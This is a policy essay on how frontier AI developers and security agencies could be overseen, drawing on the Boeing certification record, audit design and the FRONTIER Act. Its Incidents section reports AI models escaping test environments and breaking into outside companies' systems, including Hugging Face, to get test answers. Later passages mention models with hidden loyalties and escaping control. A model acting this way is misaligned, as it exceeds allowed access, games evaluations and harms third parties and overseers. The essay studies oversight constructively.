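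OpenAI's stated remedy is to end the contract. That would hurt the Pentagon less now that it has several other suppliers, and the June memorandum encourages agencies to use rival companies so that they never depend on one supplier. A company that ended its contract would lose income and risk the treatment Anthropic received. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar action. A company that sued instead would probably need classified records to prove its case.

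Contract terms are therefore more dependable when they restrict which offices get a model and where it runs than when they restrict what it is used for. Enforcing a limit on use requires someone who can see both the requests and the data behind them. Claude Gov already records a risk score for each request. Anthropic cannot read these scores, but an auditor inside the government could, and the Pentagon's inspector general would be the obvious choice. None of the clauses OpenAI has published provides for such an audit, and Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025.

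## AI developers as overseers of their own systems

For most decisions about a frontier model, the developer is the only overseer. It chooses the tests, judges the results and decides when to release the model. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework but lets them write it, and federal testing before release is voluntary. The questions that apply to government agencies therefore apply to developers too: how have they behaved, and how likely were outsiders to notice bad behavior?

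AI developers have short records. OpenAI dates from 2015, Anthropic from 2021 and xAI from 2023. DeepMind is older, but Google merged it with another research team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Anthropic published the industry's first detailed policy on catastrophic risks in September 2023, so no company has followed such a policy for much more than three years.

### Safety commitments

In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that share, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. In April 2025 the company revised its safety framework to let it relax some safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protections. It said it would publicly announce any such change.

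Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's safety measures. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter protections the policy required, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. In February 2026 it dropped the firm promise to pause. According to Time, it argued that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors carried on.

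Google and xAI were among the companies that pledged at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks and report on their models' risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the pledge, and Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. In February 2025, Google had also deleted a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished framework and released Grok 4 that July without a safety report. It published the framework and the report in August.

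These episodes are not a reliable basis for ranking the companies, because a company that promises less has fewer promises to break. Anthropic's detailed policy gave critics more to check than xAI's brief one did. Anthropic also changed its rule openly rather than breaking it. But a promise gives outsiders little protection if the company can rewrite it once it becomes hard to keep, as with the FBI guidelines that successive attorneys general loosened.

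### Staff who raise concerns

Employees at a developer see things that outsiders can't, so silencing them lowers the chance that anyone will discover misconduct. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention the agreement. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman said he had not known about that threat and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released former staff from the ban on criticism.

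The agreements are evidence of concealment even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, because the threat alone could keep people quiet. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024 one of its founders said the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside model evaluator, and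 said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing what the researchers sent and what the rules said. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule and still frighten other employees into telling evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce the doubt by letting someone independent read the investigation file.

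Google had a similar dispute before it formed Google DeepMind. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, left after managers objected to a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later it dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. There is too little public information about how xAI has treated such staff to make a useful comparison.

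### Incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. The activity went undetected for days. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) called the incident a foreseeable failure of governance, because OpenAI had deliberately run the test without some of its safeguards.

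Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had got into the systems of three other companies some months earlier. A contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access, and nobody noticed the intrusions at the time. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman has a stake in the argument because he runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification bodies. The point holds for Anthropic's break-ins, which might have stayed unknown if the company had not looked. It is weaker for OpenAI's, because Hugging Face's security team noticed the intruder and could have disclosed the break-in itself.

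Anthropic's search made its record look worse, but it also counts in the company's favour. By August, three companies had disclosed such a break-in, the third being Meta. Google DeepMind and xAI were not among them, but the lack of a disclosure is weak evidence about their models unless they searched their records as thoroughly as Anthropic did. An outsider comparing the companies should first ask each one which logs it reviewed and who checked the review.

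xAI's best-known failures happened in public. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X, and around the start of 2026 users had it produce sexualised images of real people. xAI apologised for the Hitler posts and explained the software change behind them. But millions of people could already see them, so the apology is poor evidence that the company would disclose a failure inside its own laboratory.

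### Costly restraint

A company that gives up revenue for safety provides better evidence of its commitment than one that publishes a policy, because a company that only wanted to look responsible would avoid the cost. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short in tests of whether it behaved as intended, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a successor in November.

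Anthropic held back Mythos in the spring and lost government business by refusing the Pentagon's terms. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. It may still have cost Anthropic a good deal, since a company can give up much more than the public gains.

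Developers can also become less cautious when a competitor releases a product. Google kept its conversational AI from the public for years, partly out of caution, then launched the chatbot Bard less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. xAI restricted Grok's image tool in January 2026 only after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation.

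Most of this evidence comes from the companies. They ran the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and only they know how many other models failed and were sold anyway. The main exception is the evidence about disputes with staff, which became public through leaks and through employees willing to challenge a powerful employer. OpenAI and Anthropic have the fullest records of both restraint and failure, partly because they have disclosed more. A legislature should not treat the gaps in the other two records as evidence of good conduct.

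### Boeing as its own inspector

Aviation has a much longer record of companies checking their own work. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed testing AI models in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and letting the government block or reverse the release of models that fail. In practice, the FAA leaves much of the checking to manufacturers.

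The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated certification work to aircraft manufacturers for decades, because it has too few engineers to examine every part of every aircraft and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. Under its current programme, a unit of Boeing employees performs certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA (2026) calls the unit an independent group within the company, but Boeing pays its members. The two relevant approvals are the type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, and the airworthiness certificate, which confirms that one finished aircraft is safe to operate.

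The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' command. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This is more troubling than a broken rule would have been, because it shows that completing the required steps did not ensure that the regulator understood the most dangerous part of the aircraft.

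Congressional investigators were harsher. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's release, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), quotes the Democratic majority's staff, who blamed faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing's failure to class MCAS as safety-critical helped the company avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training, according to the passage that Good Morning America quoted.

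Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA were a weak check on the company. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, at least four of the authorised employees knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An AI developer's safety staff are in a similar position, but no regulator has given them a duty to the public.

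The regulator had also grown too close to the company. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Senate Commerce Committee staff later found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. They also said senior FAA officials may have obstructed the inspector general's review. The FAA called some of the staff's allegations unsubstantiated. In December 2020 Congress barred manufacturers from interfering with employees who act for the FAA and required the agency to approve each of those employees.

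### What the FAA took away and gave back

Despite these findings, the FAA withdrew only some of Boeing's delegated authority. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production defects. Boeing kept its other delegated powers, and in 2025 the agency renewed them for three years.

The MAX's quality problems continued after the FAA took over the final check. In January 2024, when FAA inspectors had been issuing the plane's airworthiness certificates for more than four years, a panel flew off a new Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-air. Investigators found that four bolts had been missing. The FAA responded by capping MAX production at 38 aircraft a month.

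The FAA began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again on 29 September 2025. For a trial period, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued them in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months, the agency reported that both groups had made comparable findings about production quality. It allowed Boeing to issue the certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026 and promised to continue its own inspections and audits. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said the aim had been to be "more collaborative" without softening the requirements (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). The production cap rose to 42 aircraft a month and reached 47 that summer (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

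The trial was sensibly designed, since the aircraft came from the same factories in the same months and only the inspectors changed. It provided better evidence than the sworn statements that persuaded the FISA Court to restore the NSA's access to phone records in 2009. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA would compare their findings, so they may have been more careful than they will be in five years.

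The trial was also too small to say much about rare defects. Suppose Boeing certified 200 aircraft during it and missed no serious defect in any of them. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 1.5%, because

1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

At 47 aircraft a month, such a rate would mean about eight defective aircraft a year. An AI developer releases far fewer products. Even if it made ten release decisions without a serious mistake, its true error rate could be as high as 26%.

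The trial is also limited because it tested the checking of finished aircraft for airworthiness certificates, whereas Boeing's worst failure, MCAS, was in the approval of a design. The FAA seems to have recognised this difference. When it approved a smaller version of the MAX in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas. Deciding whether a new AI model is safe is more like approving a design than inspecting the next aircraft off the line, so the return of routine checks to Boeing is weak support for letting developers approve their own models.

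### Auditors from outside

A private auditor is more independent of the developer than a team of its own employees. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts verify companies' safety claims using confidential information, including the models' internals, records of decisions and interviews with staff. They define four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, at which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible, so audits currently offer the least protection against developers that would deceive their auditors.

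The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would make two kinds of outside check compulsory.

| | Compliance auditor | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers need one | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
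| Main question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the developer's practices good enough? |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who first receives the report | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department at the same time |
| Payment | By the developer, regardless of the result | The developer hires the verifier, under conflict-of-interest rules still to be written |

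In her analysis of a similar plan from OpenAI, Khan objects that a compliance audit tests a company against rules the company wrote. The bill's verifier would apply an outside standard, but under that standard a model's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A useful enough model could pass despite a considerable chance of disaster, and a private firm would be deciding how much danger the public should accept.

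On paper, verifiers would have strong access. They could demand unredacted records, access to computer systems and interviews with staff. Developers could impose security rules, but these would have to be narrow, and the verifier would have to report anything that limited its work. The government could also order an extra assessment at any time. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that oversight will still begin too late without records made at the time of each decision. Anthropic, for example, could find its old break-ins only because it had kept the logs.

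According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to inform the commerce secretary but no power to stop the model. The secretary could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one. Separating the finding from the decision gives the developer a fairer hearing, but it makes suspension depend on a political appointee.

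### Who pays the auditor

The bill's main weakness is that developers would choose their verifiers. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If three verifiers shared five clients, a verifier with two clients would lose half its income when one left. Licensing would exclude the least independent verifiers, but licensed ones would still have a reason to keep their clients happy.

Auditors can become too accommodating even when a client is a small part of their business. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet Andersen still approved accounts that hid enormous debts. The fees mattered much more to the Houston office that handled Enron. After the collapse, Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues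 want a similar board for AI.

Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest, because banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis. Honest analysts would also have made mistakes before a housing crash that few people predicted, so that figure alone doesn't show how much the fees distorted the ratings.

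A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives clearer evidence. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, the auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that a second team would repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it cannot fully separate the effect of the payment from the effect of the repeat checks.

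The FRONTIER Act contains only part of this arrangement. It would let the government order a repeat assessment, but it would not require verifiers to be assigned at random or paid from a common fund. A repeat check is also less decisive for AI than for smoke, because two competent teams may disagree about the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe, except over deaths and serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, since one claim could bankrupt them. But the threat of lawsuits helps make financial auditors careful. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing a licence. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy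 that the developer ignored. Verifiers would therefore have some reason to report every doubt, which would at least counteract the pressure to please the client.

Khan suggests that because there are so few laboratories to examine, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. They would not depend on developers for income, but they could face political pressure and the secrecy that surrounds the NSA's tests.

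OpenAI has endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The endorsement is modest evidence of good faith, because the bill would also block new state rules on the same subjects, as OpenAI had requested in June. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that after the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add model containment requirements and pushed for a committee vote in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month. It will expire in early January unless Congress passes it.

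## Ways to grant power to an institution with a bad record

Every candidate for overseeing frontier models has a weakness in its record or incentives. Private auditors, for example, would be paid by the companies they judge. A legislature can grant power to such a body without trusting it completely, by dividing the power, limiting it, or taking it back when something goes wrong. Each of these methods works better against some kinds of misconduct than others.

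### Splitting testing from use

An agency that only tests a model has less opportunity to misuse it than one that also uses it for spying, and less to gain from a biased result. The Federation of American Scientists proposes outside checks that would separate some of the roles the NSA now combines, although government agencies would keep the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

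The extra step takes time and money. The Federation thinks the cost is manageable because the research centres that would do the checking already have the facilities and Pentagon contracts. But those contracts make the centres depend on the department that contains the NSA. A split can also leave old habits in place, as it did at the nuclear regulator after 1974. And testers may still tell colleagues who break into foreign networks about the flaws a model finds, unless someone tracks who is told about each flaw.

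### Requiring two approvals

Requiring a second approval stops one official or agency from acting alone. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, recommends this requirement for several dangerous steps. For example, an order to a large group of autonomous weapons might need approval from several people, and a court might be able to veto the order.

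Suppose that each of two bodies wrongly approves 30% of the abuses it considers. If their mistakes are independent, both approve an abuse only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the second approval adds nothing and 30% get through. For a correlation ρ between their decisions, the share is

0.3² + ρ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.09 + 0.21ρ

A correlation of 0.5 therefore lets through 19.5%, more than twice the independent figure.

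One person who can dismiss or command both bodies can push the correlation towards 1. Even the 30% figure assumes that pressure from above doesn't make either body more lenient. If a president wanted a particular abuse and threatened both agencies, both might approve it almost every time.

The NSA and CAISI both answer to the president, so requiring both to approve would give much less protection than the 9% figure would imply. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can no longer easily create a second executive-branch approver that the president does not control.

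The ruling also complicates an earlier proposal for making a possible government project to build AI that matches people at all mental work safer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, decide whether the project could train larger models or use new ones internally. The riskiest decisions would need more than a simple majority. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the members of a board with such binding powers. Members of a board that only gave advice might keep some protection from dismissal, but the project could ignore their advice.

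Independent approval would have to come from outside the executive branch, such as from a judge or the developer, which can decline to hand over its model. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could not provide it, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress may not give executive power to an official it can remove. Independent bodies can also fail together if they rely on the same information. The FISA Court's judges did not work for the president, but they renewed the phone-records programme based on false reports from the NSA.

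Requiring a second approval also blocks more proper requests. If each body independently refuses 10% of them by mistake, the two together refuse 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

### Access in tiers

Tiered access limits how much harm a breach can do. At the lowest tier, an overseer might send requests to a model that runs on someone else's computers. At a higher tier, the overseer might examine the model's internal workings, and at the highest it might receive a copy of the model.

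Forethought applies the same idea to deciding who may use an AI system's most dangerous abilities. It would make strategic advice widely available and give hacking ability first to people who defend critical systems. It would keep weapons research restricted, but have several government bodies supervise it. Forethought considers access by a single actor the worst arrangement for coup risk, because nobody else would have the means to resist.

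A tester on a low tier may miss a danger that is visible only in the model's internals. Tiers also give power to whoever assigns them. The Center for American Progress points out that, without public rules, the administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. Published criteria would make such favouritism easier to prove.

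### Expiry dates

If a power has an expiry date, its supporters have to gather the votes to keep it, instead of its opponents having to gather the votes to end it. This helps against abuses that continue mainly because nobody reconsiders them.

The FRONTIER Act would put this into practice for emergency orders against AI models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the commerce secretary could renew a final order after 90 days only with a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would state the conditions for lifting it. A developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

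When a power has an expiry date, renewing it can become routine. President Bush renewed his warrantless surveillance programme every month or two for years. An expiry date works better if the renewing body must first read a report by someone other than the agency that wants the power. An expiry date can also end a useful power because legislators are deadlocked over something else.

### Logs that an outsider can read

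In its 2026 list of policy ideas, Forethought proposes that Congress require complete logs of how the government uses AI and treat those logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious activity to a body such as the FISA Court or a congressional committee, and the GAO would get more capacity to audit AI in national security. Forethought argues that AI systems are easier to audit than people because they write out their reasoning and create records automatically. That reasoning does not always accurately explain why they acted, so auditors also need a record of the systems' actions.

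Logs mainly prevent concealment, and they deter people who expect someone to read them. But an auditor who reads only a small sample can miss rare violations. If 20 of 10,000 requests to a model break the rules, an auditor who reads 300 at random has a 46% chance of seeing at least one of the 20, and would need to read about 1,400 for a 95% chance. Automated screening of the whole log could do better if it recognised the violations.

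A complete record of an intelligence agency's requests would be valuable to foreign spies, so it would need expensive protection. It would also miss anything done outside the logged system, such as the FBI's uncounted searches. Employees can sometimes reveal what a log leaves out, so Forethought wants national security staff to have better protection when they report concerns to Congress. The FRONTIER Act omits the whistleblower protections that were in the earlier House draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

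### Suspension and return

Under automatic suspension, an agency loses access as soon as it commits a specified violation, and someone must then justify restoring that access. This prevents the agency from doing what Europol did with its data, which was to keep what it had gained while officials argued about the consequences.

Suspending the agency's power after a violation can remove a useful tool at a bad moment. It also gives the agency a reason to hide violations. Suppose that suspension is a penalty of 20 units and that outsiders discover 30% of the violations the agency does not report. Hiding a violation then carries an average penalty of 6 units, so the agency benefits from reporting only if the penalty for a reported violation is below 6. A sensible rule would reserve full suspension for serious violations and those the agency failed to report promptly.

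An agency that can never regain a power has little reason to fix its problems. The FISA Court in 2009 and the FAA in its dealings with Boeing both returned powers after seeing evidence of improvement. The best evidence comes from an outsider who tests for the failure that caused the suspension. For instance, if an outside team finds no violations in 300 randomly chosen requests, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% break the rules. Such testing costs money and keeps the agency waiting, and staff may behave better during the test than they will later.

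### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

Most of these designs restrict the people who use a model. "Law-following AI" restricts the model itself by training it to obey the law as well as its instructions, so that it refuses unlawful orders, as some soldiers and officials would. Forethought recommends such training for government systems, and testing by several independent groups. It also wants outside auditors to check for "secret loyalties", meaning hidden training that makes a model serve one person or group.

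The difficulty is deciding what the law requires. A model may receive conflicting accounts of the facts, or an order may be dangerous without being illegal. Forethought considers three ways to settle unclear cases and finds a problem with each:

- The model could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but this would give the authors too much power, since nobody else may know what they intended.
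- It could predict how a court or committee would rule, but that body could then use widely deployed AI systems to seize power.
- It could interpret the text for itself, but might then act on a loophole that nobody had foreseen.

This choice would have mattered in the phone-records programme. Government lawyers and a judge accepted the programme in 2006, so a model that deferred to official interpretations would have helped to run it. A model that relied on its own reading might have refused, but then software would have been overruling a court.

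Law-following AI seems more useful against blatant abuses, such as an order to arrest members of Congress during a coup, than against programmes with a plausible legal defence. It will also sometimes refuse a lawful order, which could lead to deaths in combat. And a leader could order officials to remove the training. Forethought accepts this risk, but expects that many people would seize power only if it were easy, so even removable safeguards could prevent some attempts.

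A developer that added such training on its own could lose government business, given how the Pentagon has treated Anthropic's restrictions, so Congress would probably have to require the training.

### What could pass from January 2027

Democrats are planning many AI bills for when they take control of Congress in January, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The proposals would require independent testing of advanced systems, according to a Reuters report relayed in EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). McQue's *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026) reports that the bills face stiff opposition from the Trump administration. The president can veto any of them, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

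The conditions most likely to become law are therefore modest ones attached to a bill the president wants. Forethought recommends using the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass. Those bills could require logs, GAO audits and reports to committees. The defence bill usually passes in December, though, so new rules might not take effect until 2028. Congress could act sooner on Section 702, because the law has lapsed and collection under it must stop in March. In exchange for renewing it, Congress could demand limits on AI searches of intercepted messages and complete logs of those searches.

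Independent testing and temporary emergency powers also have some support in both parties. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act each have sponsors from both. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Sponsors would have to reintroduce both bills in January. Some in the industry objected to licensed audits in the earlier House draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

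A board with power to overrule the president has little chance of being created, because Trump would probably veto it. The administration could adopt other safeguards immediately, but the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that a later administration could undo them just as easily.

### Terms for a 30-day look

The White House order provides for up to 30 days of early access to a covered model but does not specify the details of the protections. The following terms are one way to fill them in.

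A research centre that gets no money from the NSA runs the model on sealed computers, so that no overseer holds a copy, and logs every request. Three bodies then receive different rights.

| Term | NSA | CAISI | Private auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Measure hacking ability only | Repeat a random sample of the NSA's tests, and test for other dangers | Check that both agencies obey their terms |
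| Access | Requests to the model, days 1–20 | Requests and internal workings, days 1–30 | All logs from day 1, and the model only to rerun a disputed test |
| Software flaws found | Send all to the government clearinghouse within 72 hours and keep none for spying | Send all within 72 hours | Compare the logs with the flaws sent |
| Reports | Full results to the developer, the inspector general and the intelligence committees | Public summary within 60 days | Same report, at the same time, to the developer, the inspector general and Congress |
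| After a serious violation | Access ends, and returns for a later model only after a clean outside check of 300 requests | A national laboratory takes over until an outside check is clean | Loses its licence until a second auditor has checked its work |

Access keys expire every seven days. The research centre renews them only if the auditor confirms that the logs are complete, so access lapses if the auditor cannot see the logs. A longer review or a new use of the model requires the developer's written consent and notice to the intelligence committees. The arrangement ends after two years unless Congress renews it.

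The NSA's terms are the strictest because it has the most to gain from a flaw. It would lose some intelligence under them, but it could still use the released model to search for flaws, as other customers can. CAISI's main weakness is that officials can silence it, so a statute should require it to publish. The auditor's weakness is that it depends on clients. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would already bar compliance auditors from having a financial interest in the developer. The terms proposed here would add random assignment and payment from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment.

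Some gaps would remain. An NSA analyst could remember a flaw and use it later without copying anything. A developer that feared retaliation might consent to any new use. The president could dismiss the heads of both agencies and the NSA's inspector general, so the auditor should report directly to Congress.

### Would conditions slow an urgent response?

The objection has some merit, since a model might escape its developer's control at night, while the second approver is asleep. Forethought also acknowledges that many security measures reduce productivity, and in its 2026 list it accepts that protecting democracy is pointless if the democracy cannot survive foreign competition.

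But several of the conditions cause little delay. Logs record a test while it runs, and CAISI can repeat the NSA's tests within the same 30 days. Where approval would take too long, officials can act first and explain afterwards. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any technical employee halt the training of a dangerous model. The employee would need to justify the halt to internal reviewers within about an hour, and keeping it in place would require increasingly senior approval. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some risk that an insider would use a halt as sabotage.

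Fast communication also makes supervision less burdensome. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a US system for urgent intelligence warnings that, in its first year, cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

The rules for stopping a model can be looser than the rules for using one, because officials can usually reverse a shutdown but may not be able to reverse a cyberattack carried out with one. Shutdowns still do harm, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed, so an emergency order should expire quickly. Officials should also have to report each use of an emergency exception, since the worst abuses of surveillance powers after 2001 began as emergency measures.

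### Does every overseer need another?

If the NSA needs an auditor, that auditor needs one too, and so on without end. The FRONTIER Act adds a layer by having the GAO report annually on whether private verifiers are independent of the AI industry, but this leaves open who checks the GAO.

The chain of overseers can end because each new layer needs less power than the one before. The NSA can use a model to find dangerous flaws, its auditor mostly reads logs, and the GAO only reviews how the auditor works. A corrupt official at the GAO could hide a problem but could not break into anyone's computer. Overseers can also check one another. For example, CAISI can repeat the NSA's tests, and a developer can complain about both.

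Extra layers of oversight also bring diminishing returns. If each layer catches half of the abuses that the previous ones missed, one layer misses 50%, two miss 25% and three miss 12.5%. These figures assume that the layers fail independently. If all three overseers read the same incomplete log, the second and third may add almost nothing, so a second source of information is often worth more than a third overseer.

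AI may reduce the work such checks require. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that courts defer more to agencies that have audited their AI systems against set standards, and expects AI to help judges and legislators examine large technical records. That help would let a small staff supervise a large agency. But if the agency and its auditor use the same company's model, a flaw or hidden loyalty in that model could affect both the agency's work and the audit. The auditor should therefore use a different developer's model, and people should check some of the audit's findings by hand.
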